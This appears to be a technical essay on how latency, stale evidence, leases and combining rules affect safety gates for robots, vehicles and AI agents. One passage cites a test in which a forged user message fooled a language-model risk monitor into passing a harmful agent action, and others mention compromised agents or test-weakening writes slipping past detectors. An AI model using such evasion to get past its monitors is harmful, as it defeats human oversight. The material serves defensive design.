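### How standards turn time into distance

ISO 13855, the international standard for positioning machine safeguards, sets the distance between a safeguard and the hazard behind it:

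S = K·T + C

K is the speed at which a person approaches, T is the total time from detection until the machine stops, and C allows for how far a person can reach in before the safeguard detects them. The standard uses 1.6 m/s for a walking person and 2 m/s for a hand moving close to the machine. Its 2024 edition splits C into a reaching distance and a supplement for factors such as measurement error.

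Suppose a light curtain, a row of beams that stops a machine when someone breaks one, responds in 20 ms and the machine takes another 280 ms to stop. A person walking at 1.6 m/s covers 0.48 m in that time. If the curtain can detect objects 30 mm wide, C, the allowance for reaching through the beams before being detected, adds 0.128 m, so the curtain must be at least 0.61 m from the hazard. If worn brakes add 100 ms to the stopping time, the required distance rises by 0.16 m, and a curtain installed at 0.61 m is too close even though it still responds in 20 ms.

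A robot that shares its space with people also moves towards them. Speed and separation monitoring is a gate for this situation, and its metric is the distance between the robot and the nearest person. The industrial robot standard, ISO 10218, already included the method in its 2011 edition. A technical specification, ISO/TS 15066, added a detailed distance formula in 2016, and ISO moved that formula into the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2. With constant speeds, the required distance is

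S = v_h·(T_r + T_s) + v_r·T_r + B + C + Z

where v_h and v_r are the speeds of the person and the robot, T_r is the robot's reaction time, T_s its braking time and B its braking distance. C again allows for reach, and Z covers errors in the measured positions of both. If the system does not measure the person's speed, it has to assume 1.6 m/s directly towards the robot.

The standard is for industrial robots, but the calculation also works for the warehouse robot. At 1.2 m/s, the robot needs 0.75 s to brake after its reaction time of 0.25 s. The person covers 1.60 m in that second, and the robot covers 0.30 m before braking and 0.45 m during it. With 0.20 m for C and Z together, the required distance is 2.55 m, compared with 0.95 m for a stationary pallet. Each extra 100 ms of reaction time adds 28 cm instead of 12 cm, because the person is moving too. A reaction time of 750 ms would therefore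 require 3.95 m.

IEC 61511, the standard for safety systems in the process industries, defines the process safety time as the interval between a failure and the hazardous event that follows if the safety system does nothing. Engineers at chemical plants commonly require the safety system to respond within half of this time.

Suppose that a reactor normally runs at 8 bar, a cooling failure makes the pressure rise by 0.1 bar per second, and the vessel may burst above 14 bar. The process safety time is therefore 60 s. A gate set to shut off the feed at 11 bar triggers after 30 s. If the sensor takes 1 s, the logic 0.5 s and the valve 12 s, the pressure peaks at 12.35 bar, assuming it stops rising once the valve closes.

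The half-time rule would allow a response of 30 s, but with a threshold of 11 bar the pressure would reach exactly 14 bar. Engineers therefore have to check the threshold and the response time together. For a response of 13.5 s, the highest possible threshold is 12.65 bar, which leaves no margin for measurement error. Faster logic would barely help because the valve accounts for most of the response time. If the valve sticks and needs 30 s to close, the pressure exceeds 14 bar even though the gate triggered correctly and on time.

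### Allowing for the gate's own computing time

By the time a command takes effect, the machine is no longer in the state that the sensor measured, so the gate should predict the state at that time and calculate its metrics from that prediction. The term v·τ in Or's formula does this, assuming constant speed.

The robot's speed may change during the delay, because the previous command stays in force until the new one arrives. If that command accelerates the robot at 1 m/s², its speed rises from 1.2 to 1.45 m/s over the 250 ms delay. The robot then needs a total of 1.19 m to stop, including the distance travelled during the delay and the 0.20 m margin. This is 24 cm more than the constant-speed formula gives. A gate's prediction should therefore include the commands already on their way to the motors.

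Some controllers need to compute a new control law from time to time, along with a certificate proving that the law is safe in the current state. *Compiling Spatial Certificates into Temporal Contracts for Latency-Aware Control* (Malik, 2026) gives the example of a replacement that takes 20 ms to compute and verify when the current certificate will be valid for only another 19 ms. A scheduler that checks only whether the certificate is valid now cannot detect that the replacement will come too late.

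Malik converts the certificate's margin from a distance into a time. If a margin of size s shrinks at a rate of at most α(s), a margin of h lasts for at least

Φ = ∫₀ʰ ds/α(s)

Engineers work out this integral before release, so the gate only has to evaluate a formula. At a steady 1.2 m/s, for example, Φ is h/1.2, where h is the distance left over after braking. With 1.0 m of clear floor, h is 0.55 m, so the robot can continue for about 0.46 s before it has to brake.

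A replacement is certain to arrive in time if, when the computation starts,

Φ > L + Δt

where L is the longest time needed to compute, communicate, verify and install it, and Δt is the sampling period. The proof relies on the fact that Φ can fall by at most one second per second. After a computation of at most L, more than Δt must therefore remain, which keeps the old certificate valid until the next sample.

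The scheduler starts the computation earlier than this, when Φ falls to L + 2Δt. It checks Φ only once per period, so Φ can drop up to Δt below the trigger before the scheduler detects it, and the second Δt covers that drop. If Φ falls to Δt or less, the system switches to its fallback, because the certificate might expire before the next check.

Suppose the robot needs 300 ms to compute a replacement and samples every 100 ms. The computation has to start while more than 400 ms remains, so 460 ms is enough. After 300 ms, the robot has moved 0.36 m, leaving h at 0.19 m and about 158 ms of validity.

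The theorem assumes that the fallback takes over instantly, but the robot's budget includes 50 ms for actuation. The robot therefore has to switch to the fallback at 150 ms instead of 100 ms, and the latest starting point for the computation rises from 400 to 450 ms. It still meets this requirement, but by only about 8 ms.

Malik tested the rule in simulations of one car following another. It kept the car within its safety limit in every setting, as did a scheduler that simulated the cars' future motion at each sample. Schedulers that waited for the gap to fall to a fixed distance acted too late. The rule took a median of 2 µs to evaluate, compared with 121 µs for the simulation. But in most settings the rule never had to start a computation, and it never started more than eight in any setting. The proof is therefore better evidence for the rule than these tests, but the proof depends on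 L being a true worst case.

While a safety filter computes a correction, the old command stays in effect and may become unsafe. *Compute-Constrained Safety Filters with Neuromorphic Event Triggering* (Ogri, Owolabi and colleagues, 2026) describes an event-triggered filter, which computes a new command only when it needs one and starts early enough that the old command remains safe until the new one is ready.

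Suppose a barrier function allows the robot's spare distance h to shrink at a rate of at most 4h per second. At a steady 1.2 m/s, the robot meets this condition until h falls below 0.30 m. If computing and applying a new command takes 150 ms, the robot travels another 0.18 m in that time. The filter must therefore start computing the command while h is at least 0.48 m.

The new command also has to be safe when it arrives, although the filter computed it from an older state. Ogri and colleagues therefore require it to satisfy the barrier condition with some slack, δ, where

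δ > (a + b)·T + κ

T is the delay. The slack can shrink at a rate of up to b while the new command is waiting and up to a once it is in force, so b·T covers the slack lost during the wait and a·T leaves enough for the next computation. The allowance κ is for the trigger, which sums a warning signal over time and starts the computation once the total reaches a threshold.

This condition limits how slow the computer can be. A longer delay requires more slack, and the motors or thrusters can provide only a limited amount. If the delay requires more than that, no threshold makes the method work, and the designer needs a faster computer, a stronger actuator or a less demanding task.

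The filter holds any early result until the full delay has passed, to keep the delay constant. Within that time, the solver must find a command that meets the tightened condition, but it doesn't have to be the best one. The proof covers linear systems with bounded disturbances and assumes that the solver always meets its deadline. In a simulated spacecraft approach, the method kept the spacecraft safe with fewer computations than a filter that ran at regular intervals.

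### Fast gates for motion, slow gates for plans

The time per decision differs by a factor of about a million between the fastest and slowest gates:

| Gate | Time | Distance covered at 1.2 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Door-lock conditions, checked within one program | 13.7 µs (median) | 0.02 mm |
| Motor-drive filter | 28.04 µs (worst case) | 0.03 mm |
| Door-lock conditions, checked through a message broker | 0.98 ms (median) | 1.2 mm |
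| Language models reading the door-lock policy as prose | 0.42–5.37 s | 0.5–6.4 m |
| LEASH with a decision model | about 1.5–2 s | 1.8–2.4 m |
| LEASH with a general-purpose model, first tests | about 20 s | 24 m |

These gates did different jobs on different hardware, and only the motor-drive figure is a bound, but their latencies differ enough to determine what each gate can do. A robot that can stop in less than a metre would travel 24 m before one of these checks finished, so that check is too slow to gate the robot's next movement.

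For the faster gates, communication can take longer than the decision. Zhan and colleagues found that, without a gate, a door-lock request took 0.54 ms to pass through the message broker, the program that relays messages between agents. The gate added 0.44 ms, including 0.39 ms to read the current state of the home. An extra half-millisecond makes no difference to a door lock, but it would last more than three of the motor drive's control periods.

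A fast gate can be at least as accurate as a slower one. In the door-lock tests, language models that had the complete policy and a tool for checking the state of the home still carried out 25% of unauthorized requests on average. The compiled conditions let through none of the 682 generated violations. Compiled rules should do well on this task because every condition is an exact comparison.

Language models were much better at writing these conditions in advance. Six model configurations each translated five written policies into code. An automatic check accepted 28 of the 30 results at once and the other two after one correction. One of the models, Mistral Small, took 4.9 to 6.5 s per policy. That would be far too slow for each decision in a moving robot, but the delay doesn't matter when the model translates each policy once, before the gate starts running.

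Semantic hazards, such as a phone held over water, still need a model at run time, and a slower model can judge them more accurately. With LEASH's default reviewer, the fast decision model Jev, the first gate correctly classified 81.20% of instructions as safe or unsafe. When Zhu and colleagues replaced Jev with the slower, general-purpose GPT-6 Luna, accuracy rose to 85.75%. With GPT-6 Astra controlling the simulated robot, the change also raised the rate of safe success from 80.80% to 88.41%.

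GPT-6 Luna was still impractical. A task needed ten or more gate calls, and at 20 s each, ten calls would add 200 s to runs that took about 245 s without a gate. In later measurements, a review took about 12 s, so ten reviews would still add two minutes. With Jev, the average run took 4 s longer, an increase of 1.66%. Ten Jev calls at 1.5 to 2 s each should take 15 to 20 s, so the planner may have saved time elsewhere, or variation between runs may have hidden some of the added time.

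A robot arm can tolerate these delays because it can hold still while the gate checks its next action. A software agent can usually wait too, since a database write does no harm until it runs. A rolling robot or an aircraft keeps moving during the check, so a slow gate has to finish before the machine reaches the part of the plan being checked.

For the warehouse robot, the slow gate should start reviewing the next stretch of aisle when the approved route still extends at least

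v·T_gate + d

ahead, where T_gate is the longest review time and d is the stopping distance. At 1.2 m/s, a review of 2 s needs 3.35 m of approved route, and one of 20 s needs almost 25 m. If the approval doesn't come in time, the robot can still stop within the part that the gate has already approved. A fast gate has to check the clearance throughout, because a person could step into an approved aisle.

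Kim and colleagues suggest that the fast gate should make cautious adjustments while the slow gate is still running. The slow gate's findings can also become limits that the fast gate enforces. For example, suppose a child approaches a robot carrying a hot pan. The slow gate's semantic check identifies the burn risk, and the fast gate keeps the robot 1.0 m from the child instead of the 0.3 m needed to avoid a collision. The robot can slow down and choose another place to put the pan, which is safer than stopping next to the child while holding it. Kim and colleagues give no test results for this proposal, and the semantic check still has to recognize the danger in time.

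### Missed deadlines

If the gate has not returned a result by its deadline, the system should treat the action as refused, because nothing has shown that the action is safe. The timer that enforces the deadline should run independently of the gate's software, since a frozen program cannot signal that it has missed the deadline. The timer should also start the fallback early enough for it to work, which for the warehouse robot means within the 250 ms budget.

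The motor controller should reject permissions that arrive after the deadline. At 1.2 m/s, a permission that is half a second late applies to a position 0.6 m behind the robot. Every decision therefore needs an expiry time that the motor controller can check. Repeating the last permitted command is also dangerous, unless the gate has already established that the command will remain safe for another cycle.

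A strict deadline can cause many needless stops. If 1% of decisions are late, a robot that makes ten a second and stops at every late one would stop 360 times an hour. Engineers can reduce the number of stops by reserving enough distance for the robot to continue through missed decisions. At 1.2 m/s the robot travels 12 cm per cycle, so continuing through two missed decisions and stopping at the third requires 1.19 m of clearance instead of 0.95 m. If late decisions were independent, three in a row would happen about once in 28 hours. In practice, an overloaded processor is likely to miss several in succession, so engineers need to measure how long runs of late decisions last as well as how often decisions are late.

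## How old the evidence may be

A gate can meet every deadline and still permit a dangerous action if its evidence was already out of date when the decision began. Evidence age is the time from the measurement to the gate's check, and the check-to-use gap is the time from that check to the action taking effect. The third premise of the safety argument requires the measurement to remain valid through both.

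A fast decision on old evidence can therefore be worse than a slow one on fresh evidence. Suppose the warehouse robot detects people in the aisle with a ceiling camera. One gate decides in 10 ms from a reading that is already 2 s old. Another takes a new reading first and needs 500 ms in total. By the time each gate decides, a person walking at 1.6 m/s could have moved about 3.2 m since the first gate's reading, but only 0.8 m since the second's.

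Engineers can convert the age of a distance reading into a safety margin because people and robots have a top speed. But the state of a computer's software or an approval can change completely in an instant, so the only protection is a limit on how old the evidence may be.

### Remote attestation

Remote attestation lets one computer check what software another is running. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, describe the standard scheme for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the internet's technical standards. An attester produces evidence about itself, a verifier checks the evidence against a policy, and a relying party uses the result to make a decision. For example, equipment that controls traffic or a power grid might accept commands only from devices that pass.

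The evidence usually consists of hashes, short fingerprints computed from the contents of files, which change when the files change. Each layer of software measures the next one before starting it, so the firmware hashes the program that loads the operating system, and that program hashes the operating system's core. A security chip, the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), records the hashes and signs them with a protected key. The verifier checks the signature and compares the hashes with approved values. Birkholz and colleagues point out that the chip doesn't collect measurements itself, so the result also depends on the component that supplies them.

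A signature stays valid long after the software has changed, so the verifier also needs to know when the measurement took place. The IETF architecture lists three mechanisms for this: timestamps from synchronized clocks, nonces and epoch IDs. A nonce is a random number that the verifier sends with its request, so evidence that includes it must be newer than the request. An epoch ID works similarly, but many devices share the same one, and it changes from time to time.

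### An ambulance and a traffic light

Nikou, Kekatos and colleagues (2026), in *Mission-Aware Attestation Envelopes for Time-Critical Autonomous Action*, apply attestation to an emergency vehicle that asks a traffic light for priority:

1. The vehicle reaches a trigger point at a distance d from the junction, travelling at a speed v.
2. Its on-board unit sends a hardware address and a hash of its firmware to a roadside computer.
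3. The roadside computer looks for both in a table of registered vehicles. It then asks a verifier whether its own software is intact, because a hacked roadside computer could grant any request.
4. The verifier returns the result of its latest check and the time of the evidence behind it.
5. The gate permits or refuses the request, and a permit changes the light.

The check on the vehicle is new each time, but the verifier checks the roadside computer only once every T seconds.

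If the vehicle makes its request at time t_r, the gate has D = d/v seconds before the vehicle arrives. The gate decides at t_d, using evidence from time t_a. F_max is the greatest evidence age that the policy accepts. Nikou and colleagues define two margins:

response margin = D − (t_d − t_r)

freshness margin = F_max − (t_d − t_a)

The gate permits the request if the integrity check has passed and neither margin is negative. Otherwise it reports the first condition that failed, in the order integrity, freshness, lateness. With D = 2 s and F_max = 5 s, the four outcomes look like this:

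| Integrity check | Time to decide | Evidence age at the decision | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | 0.5 s | 1.5 s | Permit |
| Failed | 0.5 s | 1.5 s | Refused for integrity |
| Passed | 0.5 s | 6 s | Refused as stale |
| Passed | 2.5 s | 3 s | Refused as late |

A gate that reads only the verifier's latest result would permit the third request, because the computer is still marked as trusted in that result. Operators can also use the reason for a refusal to work out what to repair. If the roadside computer has been tampered with, they need to take it out of service, but if the decision was late, a faster network or an earlier trigger point may be enough.

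### How refresh intervals turn into distance

The vehicle and the junction were simulated, but the security hardware was real, including a microcontroller as the on-board unit and a Linux computer with a TPM as the roadside unit. In 50 runs without competing network traffic, a decision took 423 ms on average, with a 95th percentile of 559.2 ms. Querying the verifier accounted for 33 ms of that average.

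Nikou and colleagues combined these times with four trigger distances from 20 to 150 m, three speeds from 50 to 110 km/h, and five evidence ages, giving 60 operating points. They counted a point as feasible if at least 95% of the measured decision times satisfied the contract. They set F_max equal to D, so the evidence could be no older than the time the vehicle had left when it made the request.

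Under this rule, the minimum trigger distance has a simple formula. Let φ be the fraction of the refresh interval that has passed when the request arrives, so that the evidence is already φT old. If the decision takes a time L, the evidence is φT + L old when the gate decides. The request passes the freshness test if

φT + L ≤ d/v

The response test requires only L ≤ d/v, so any request that passes the freshness test passes both. For 95% of the measured runs to pass, L must be replaced by Q, their 95th percentile. Solving for the distance gives

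d_min = v·(Q + φT)

At 110 km/h, or 30.6 m/s, a request that arrives just after a refresh needs 30.6 × 0.559 = 17 m. Requests can arrive at any time, though, so a deployment has to allow for φ = 1:

| Refresh interval | Feasible operating points | Minimum distance at 110 km/h with the oldest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 54 of 60 | 32 m |
| 1 s | 52 of 60 | 48 m |
| 2 s | 46 of 60 | 78 m |
| 5 s | 35 of 60 | 170 m |
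| 10 s | 24 of 60 | 323 m |

The verifier is configured to refresh the evidence every 2 s and tolerates gaps of up to 10 s. If the trigger is 20 m from the junction and the speed is 110 km/h, the evidence must be no more than 95 ms old when the request arrives. With refreshes 2 s apart, only about one request in 20 would meet that limit.

Refreshing more often helps more than deciding faster. Halving the 2 s refresh interval shortens the minimum distance by 31 m, while halving the decision time shortens it by 9 m. The interval can also be changed in the configuration, whereas a faster decision may require new hardware or a better network.

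These distances depend heavily on the choice of F_max = D, which Nikou and colleagues describe as a conservative policy rather than a property of attestation. This policy is hard to justify on security grounds, because the chance that someone tampered with the roadside computer in the last two seconds doesn't depend on the speed of an approaching ambulance. With a fixed F_max of 3 s and a 2 s interval, the evidence would have been fresh enough in all 50 runs, and the minimum distance at 110 km/h would be 17 m instead of 78 m. A better basis for F_max would be the harm that a compromised roadside computer could do before the next check.

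### Why late decisions can disappear from the record

The same choice has a side effect. If F_max is no greater than D, the gate can never report a decision as late. The proof assumes that the evidence already exists when the request arrives, as it does with periodic checks:

1. Since t_a ≤ t_r, the evidence age at the decision is at least the time taken to decide: t_d − t_a ≥ t_d − t_r.
2. If the decision is late, then t_d − t_r > D.
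3. If also D ≥ F_max, the evidence age is greater than F_max.

Every late decision therefore also fails the freshness test, and the gate reports staleness first. Suppose D and F_max are both 2 s, the evidence is 0.1 s old when the request arrives, and a slow network delays the decision by 2.5 s. The gate reports stale evidence, and an operator might respond by refreshing the evidence more often, which would not shorten the network delay.

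A fixed F_max can make the gate's reports depend on the vehicle's speed. With a trigger at 50 m and F_max = 3 s, a vehicle at 50 km/h has a D of 3.6 s, so the gate reports late decisions as stale. At 110 km/h, D is 1.6 s and the gate can report them as late. Recording both margins for every request would avoid the confusion, because the order of the tests affects only the label.

The masking hid nothing in this study because the slowest of the 50 decisions took 624 ms, less than the shortest D on the grid (654.5 ms). But in seven further runs, the researchers flooded the network with about 17,000 messages a second, and the slowest decision took 656 ms, slightly longer than that D. An attacker who can't forge evidence might therefore still be able to delay a decision until it is useless, although Nikou and colleagues did not attempt such an attack.

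The sample is too small to support a reliable deadline. Even 50 successes in 50 runs would show, with 95% confidence, only that at least 94% of decisions succeed, and the study gives no worst-case bound. The deadline D = d/v is also too generous, because the light needs time to change and the junction needs time to clear. The evidence ages come from the configured interval because the verifier's timestamps have a resolution of only one second.

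The integrity tests are also limited. The gate rejected an unregistered on-board unit, and the verifier detected a modified file on the roadside computer. But the verifier ran on that same computer, so an attacker who controlled it could have suppressed the result. Nikou and colleagues suggest moving the verifier to a separate computer or having the signal controller obtain the result independently.

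### Refreshing on request

One remedy is to measure again for each request. A nonce then shows that the evidence is new, but obtaining the nonce takes an extra round trip, according to IETF's *Nonce Extension for CMP/EST* (2024), a draft standard for issuing certificates.

Refreshing on request is worthwhile when a new measurement takes less time than the age of the evidence it would replace. If it added 500 ms to each decision, the minimum distance at 110 km/h would be 32 m with F_max = D, compared with 78 m for the oldest evidence at a 2 s interval. Requests that arrive just after a periodic refresh need only 17 m, so they would be worse off. Nikou and colleagues did not test refreshing on request, so the 500 ms is illustrative. A vehicle could also announce itself early so that the new evidence is ready when it reaches the trigger point.

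On-request evidence also removes the masking problem. Because t_a is now later than t_r, the evidence can be fresh even when the decision is late.

Periodic checks remain common because they don't delay individual requests, but there is little guidance on how often to run them. *ESAU* (2026), which describes a scheme for attesting groups of connected devices, reports that earlier studies offer no practical standard and uses an interval of 30 minutes to one hour. That may suit a large group of small devices, but under the traffic-light policy, a 30-minute interval would require a trigger point 55 km from the junction.

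### Leases and freshness conditions

A lease is a permission that expires automatically after a set time. Until then, the holder can act without asking again, which saves time but leaves the permission in force even if the reason for it disappears. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (2026) calculates how many unauthorized operations a compromised software agent could carry out by multiplying its operations per second by the length of the lease. An agent that performs 10,000 operations a second under a 60 s lease could carry out 600,000.

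A lease can instead expire after a fixed number of operations. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) favours this method because the limit holds however fast the agent works. But the agent then has to renew its lease more often. At 10,000 operations a second, a 100-operation lease lasts a hundredth of a second. The limit also doesn't account for how much damage each operation does, and an agent can delete a database in a single operation.

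The physical conditions for an action may no longer hold even while its lease is current. Zhan and colleagues tested this with their smart-home door lock. Each lease names its issuer, its holder and the permitted action, and it expires when the version number of the home's shared state changes. The full policy also requires that a phone, camera or door button detected the resident within the last 30 s, and it keeps the door locked in modes such as "vacation".

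The researchers sent 60 requests that the policy should refuse and 60 that it should permit. The full gate decided all 120 correctly. When they removed the two sensor conditions, the gate still refused the 36 bad requests with faulty leases, but it permitted all 24 in which the reading was too old or its source was missing or unacceptable. The oldest reading was more than 11 days old. The requests went to a test inbox, so no real door opened, but the comparison shows that the lease conditions could not replace the sensor conditions.

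A freshness limit also needs exact enforcement. When language models applied the written policy themselves, two of the six configurations accepted every reading that was 31 or 32 s old, and the other four rejected them all.

A freshness check can also be wrong if the sensor's clock and the gate's clock disagree. If the sensor's clock runs 20 s ahead, a reading that is 45 s old appears to be 25 s old and passes. Zhan and colleagues avoided this by producing the timestamps on the gate's computer. Their gate also rejects readings with future timestamps, which would otherwise seem fresh for too long.

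A recent reading can still be wrong. A stolen phone near the door produces a new reading from an accepted source. The resident could also press the button and walk away, and the system would still accept requests for the next 30 s. A shorter limit would reduce that risk, but the system would refuse more legitimate requests.

### Checking again when the action happens

A third remedy is to repeat the check immediately before the action. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) describes the problem for software agents that manage cloud computers. After a gate approves an action, another program may change the network rules or shut down the target machine before the agent carries the action out.

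Two actions can also each pass a correct check and together exceed a limit. In an example from *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (2026), a team has spent 9 of its 10 credits when two agents each ask to spend one more. Both checks use the total of 9 and pass, so the team spends 11. Human review makes this more likely because other actions can take place while a request waits for approval.

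The second check has to cover everything the approval depended on. *Consumer-Time Validity in Stateful AI Runtimes* (2026) reports a test in which one session read a file and queued a change for approval, and another session then updated the file. Before writing the change, the software rechecked who was asking, which file the change was for and whether the permission was current. It didn't check whether the file had changed, so it overwrote the newer version. The test was run only once, so it shows that this failure can happen but not how often it does.

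An approval can also go out of date while the record it covers stays the same. In *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026), an agent has approval to update a support ticket. The ticket stays at version 7, but a newer approval replaces the old one. A check on the ticket's version still passes, even though the agent no longer has valid permission. The gate therefore has to check that both the ticket and the approval are current.

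Version numbers make these checks fast. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) assigns a version number to the basis for an approval, and the system increases that number whenever a change requires a new decision. The component that carries out the action rejects approvals with an old number, and the agent can then request approval again. This works only if every action passes through that component and the numbers are up to date.

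Another program could still change the file in the short gap between comparing versions and writing. Databases close this gap with an atomic operation, which compares and writes in one step that nothing can interrupt. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) recommends an atomic check immediately before consequential effects such as deploying software. The check should cover the policy, any revocation, the scope of the action and whether somebody has already used a single-use approval.

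A long action may need further checks while it runs, because a permission checked only at the start can become outdated before the action ends. *From Evidence to Effect* (2026) tested three systems that rechecked permissions after a change. Each passed all eight tests, but the researchers designed the tests themselves and did not cover crashes or simultaneous permission changes.

### Stale measurements in a mobile network

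*Executor-Side Progressive Risk-Gated Actuation for Agentic AI in Wireless Supervisory Control* (Liu, Ma and Tafazolli, 2026) describes a gate for mobile networks that combines age limits with version checks. An AI planner might propose putting a cell to sleep to save energy because traffic is low. The gate refuses proposals based on network measurements more than 30 s old, or more than 10 s old when the aim is to protect guaranteed service levels. Before risky actions, it collects further evidence, such as whether neighbouring cells have spare capacity.

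The original measurements get older while extra evidence is being collected. In simulations, the median decision took 3 ms without extra evidence and 1.8 s with it. With that 1.8 s delay, measurements that were 9 s old on arrival would be 10.8 s old at release, which is over the 10 s limit. In some experiments, the gate checked the age again at release. In others, it kept the result from the first check, so an action could go ahead on measurements that were over the limit.

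The researchers tested the final check in a radio emulation, with simple scripts in place of AI planners. In each of 13 valid trials, the network's configuration changed while a command was pending, and the gate rejected the outdated command.

Another experiment examined leases that give one controller the exclusive right to change a resource. In each of 72 pairs of four-minute tests, the researchers ran one test with a guard that reserved the resource before each command and one without. Both setups compared version numbers, but this could not detect a conflict because another controller's lease didn't change the number. Commands went out during another controller's lease in 66 of the 72 tests without the guard and in none of the tests with it. The guard refused all 259 observed attempts.

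The guard also reduced the completion rate of requests outside the deliberate conflicts by about 8 percentage points. Some of that loss was justified, because some requests that succeeded without the guard violated a lease. But the guard could not identify the leaseholder, and it refused 368 requests from controllers that held the lease themselves.

A controller can often recover from a refusal for stale evidence by trying again with current data. In a further experiment, the controller responded to such a refusal either by waiting for its next scheduled decision or by immediately reading the current state, recalculating the command and resending it once. Resending raised the share of 405 data transfers that arrived on time from 77.3% to 89.9%, and required about 6% more commands. All 343 resent commands passed the version check.

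Version checks suit networks and databases because programs can record each change. A person stepping into a warehouse aisle doesn't update a version number, so the robot has to take a new reading instead. The safety margin must still cover how far the robot and any people move between that reading and the moment the action takes effect.

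## Combining several measurements

Most gates read several metrics and need a rule for turning them into one decision. Three rules are common:

- All must pass: the gate permits an action only if every check passes.
- Weighted score: the gate multiplies each risk signal by a weight, adds up the results, and permits the action if the total stays below a limit.
- Voting: several channels measure the same thing, and the gate refuses if a set number of them report danger. A channel is a sensor together with the comparison between its reading and the threshold.

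The right rule for combining measurements depends on whether they concern different hazards or the same one. Suppose the warehouse robot checks the clearance ahead, the weight of its load, and whether the aisle is open to robots. Five metres of clear floor does not make an overloaded robot safer, so a good result on one check should not offset a bad result on another. A two-of-three vote would let the overloaded robot drive whenever the floor was clear and the aisle was open. But if three sensors measure the same clearance and two read 3 m while the third reads 0.2 m, at least one is wrong, and voting is a reasonable way to settle the disagreement.

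Or uses the all-must-pass rule to combine seven conditions for a robot's action. They cover the meaning of the instruction, the reliability of the state estimate, physical feasibility, timing, site rules, the fallback and the audit record.

### How a score lets one hazard through

*Trust Is Not a Score* (Zabolotnii, 2026) compared an all-must-pass rule with a weighted score for an agent that writes files in a software project. Both used three yes-or-no signals: whether the write goes outside the permitted area, whether it contains a secret such as a password, and whether it tampers with the project's tests. The weights were 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25, and the weighted rule refused a write when the total reached 0.6. These numbers come from an introductory example of message screening in a vendor's documentation. There, a message with an 85% probability of being a request for credentials scores only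 0.45 × 0.85 = 0.38 and passes.

With these settings, no single hazard can stop an action, because even the largest weight is below 0.6. Zabolotnii tested the rules on 174 constructed cases, half of them harmless. Of the rest, the gate had to block 63 and send 24 to a human reviewer. An AI model that had not been shown the gate generated another 124 cases.

| | All must pass | Score, published settings | Score, tuned in hindsight |
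|---|---|---|---|
| Let through, of 63 to block | 0 | 56 | 0 |
| Let through, of 24 to review | 0 | 24 | 0 |
| Refused, of 87 harmless | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Let through, of 79 faulty actions in the blind cases | 35 | 78 | 35 |

The published settings stopped only seven actions in the first set. Each renamed test files in a way that triggered two signals, for a total of 0.45 + 0.25 = 0.70.

The zeros in the table overstate how well the all-must-pass rule works. In the first run, the rule let through seven of the 24 actions that needed review. Zabolotnii then improved the detectors and reran the same cases, so the zeros show only that the repairs worked on the cases that had exposed the gaps.

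### When the two rules agree

Zabolotnii also tried the three weights in every order with 19 thresholds. Of the 114 combinations, 30 matched the all-must-pass rule on every case, and all 30 had a threshold no higher than the smallest weight, 0.25.

To see why, suppose every signal is 0 or 1, every weight is positive, and the gate refuses when the weighted total reaches a positive threshold τ. Suppose also that each signal fires alone in at least one case.

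1. If no signal fires, the total is zero, which is below τ, so both rules permit the action.
2. If τ is no greater than the smallest weight, any signal that fires brings the total to at least τ. The score then refuses, as the all-must-pass rule does.
3. If τ is greater than the weight of some signal, the total stays below τ when that signal fires alone. The score permits the action and the all-must-pass rule refuses it.

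The two rules therefore agree on every case exactly when τ is no greater than the smallest weight. The weights then no longer matter, because any one signal is enough to refuse. The harm in this study comes from a threshold that lets a clean result on one hazard offset a bad result on another, not from addition itself.

The proof doesn't cover signals that vary continuously, and a learned score can also let one signal offset another internally. Zabolotnii cites a test by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, in which a language model rated the risk of an agent's actions and the system halted any action rated 3 out of 10 or higher. A forged user message lowered the average rating of a harmful action from 8.1 to 3.7, and in 12 of 30 runs the rating fell below 3. If a separate check had found that the message was forged, a low risk rating could not have offset that result.

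### Hazards that no check measures

An AI model wrote the blind cases after receiving only the written policy and a public description of the checks. On these cases, all-must-pass let through 35 of the 79 faulty actions, and the tuned score let through the same 35. Both rules use the same detectors, so neither can catch a hazard that no detector responds to.

Of the 35 cases, 16 were real gaps in the detectors, including passwords split across several lines and settings that silently stopped tests from running. Another 11 contained placeholder passwords that the scanner ignores on purpose, six weakened a test in a way that the detectors were never meant to catch, and two resulted from a fault in the test setup. Excluding the 17 cases beyond the detectors' purpose, the gate missed 16 of 62, or 26%.

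All of these cases are synthetic, so 26% doesn't estimate how often a gate would miss faults in real work. The comparison still helps separate the effect of the combining rule from the limits of the detectors. Changing the rule from the published score to all-must-pass stopped 43 more of the 79 faulty actions, but only new or better detectors could have stopped the remaining 35.

### When a score is the better rule

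Some signals that are weak evidence individually are strong evidence when combined. Suppose one in 10,000 uploads by a software agent leaks confidential data. A new destination, an unusually large file and an upload at night each occur in 80% of leaks and 10% of harmless uploads, independently of the others.

| Signals present | Chance of a leak | Share of all leaks | Share of harmless uploads |
|---|---|---|---|
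| None | 0.0001% | 0.8% | 72.9% |
| One | 0.004% | 9.6% | 24.3% |
| Two | 0.14% | 38.4% | 2.7% |
| Three | 4.9% | 51.2% | 0.1% |

If any one of the three signals were enough for a refusal, the gate would refuse 27% of harmless uploads. Most of these would have only one signal, which leaves the chance of a leak at 0.004%. If the harm from leaks and needless refusals justifies a 1% limit on the chance of a leak, the gate should refuse only when all three signals are present. It would then stop about half the leaks and one in 1,000 harmless uploads.

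A weighted score does this correctly. A present signal multiplies the odds of a leak by 0.8/0.1 = 8, and an absent one multiplies them by 0.2/0.9, or about 0.22. Taking natural logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so a present signal adds 2.08 to the score and an absent one subtracts 1.50. A limit of 1% corresponds to a score of about 4.6. Three present signals give a score of 6.2, while two present and one absent give 2.7.

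This method's weakness is that it assumes the signals are independent. A harmless nightly backup to a new server would produce all three signals, and the score would count that one cause three times.

Engineers can combine a score with the all-must-pass rule by making a limit on the score one of the checks. An upload that contains a recognized password then fails regardless of its score, and an upload with no definite fault can still fail because several weak signals coincide. Zabolotnii similarly holds that low confidence may reduce an agent's permissions, but high confidence never overrides a failed check.

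### The arithmetic of voting

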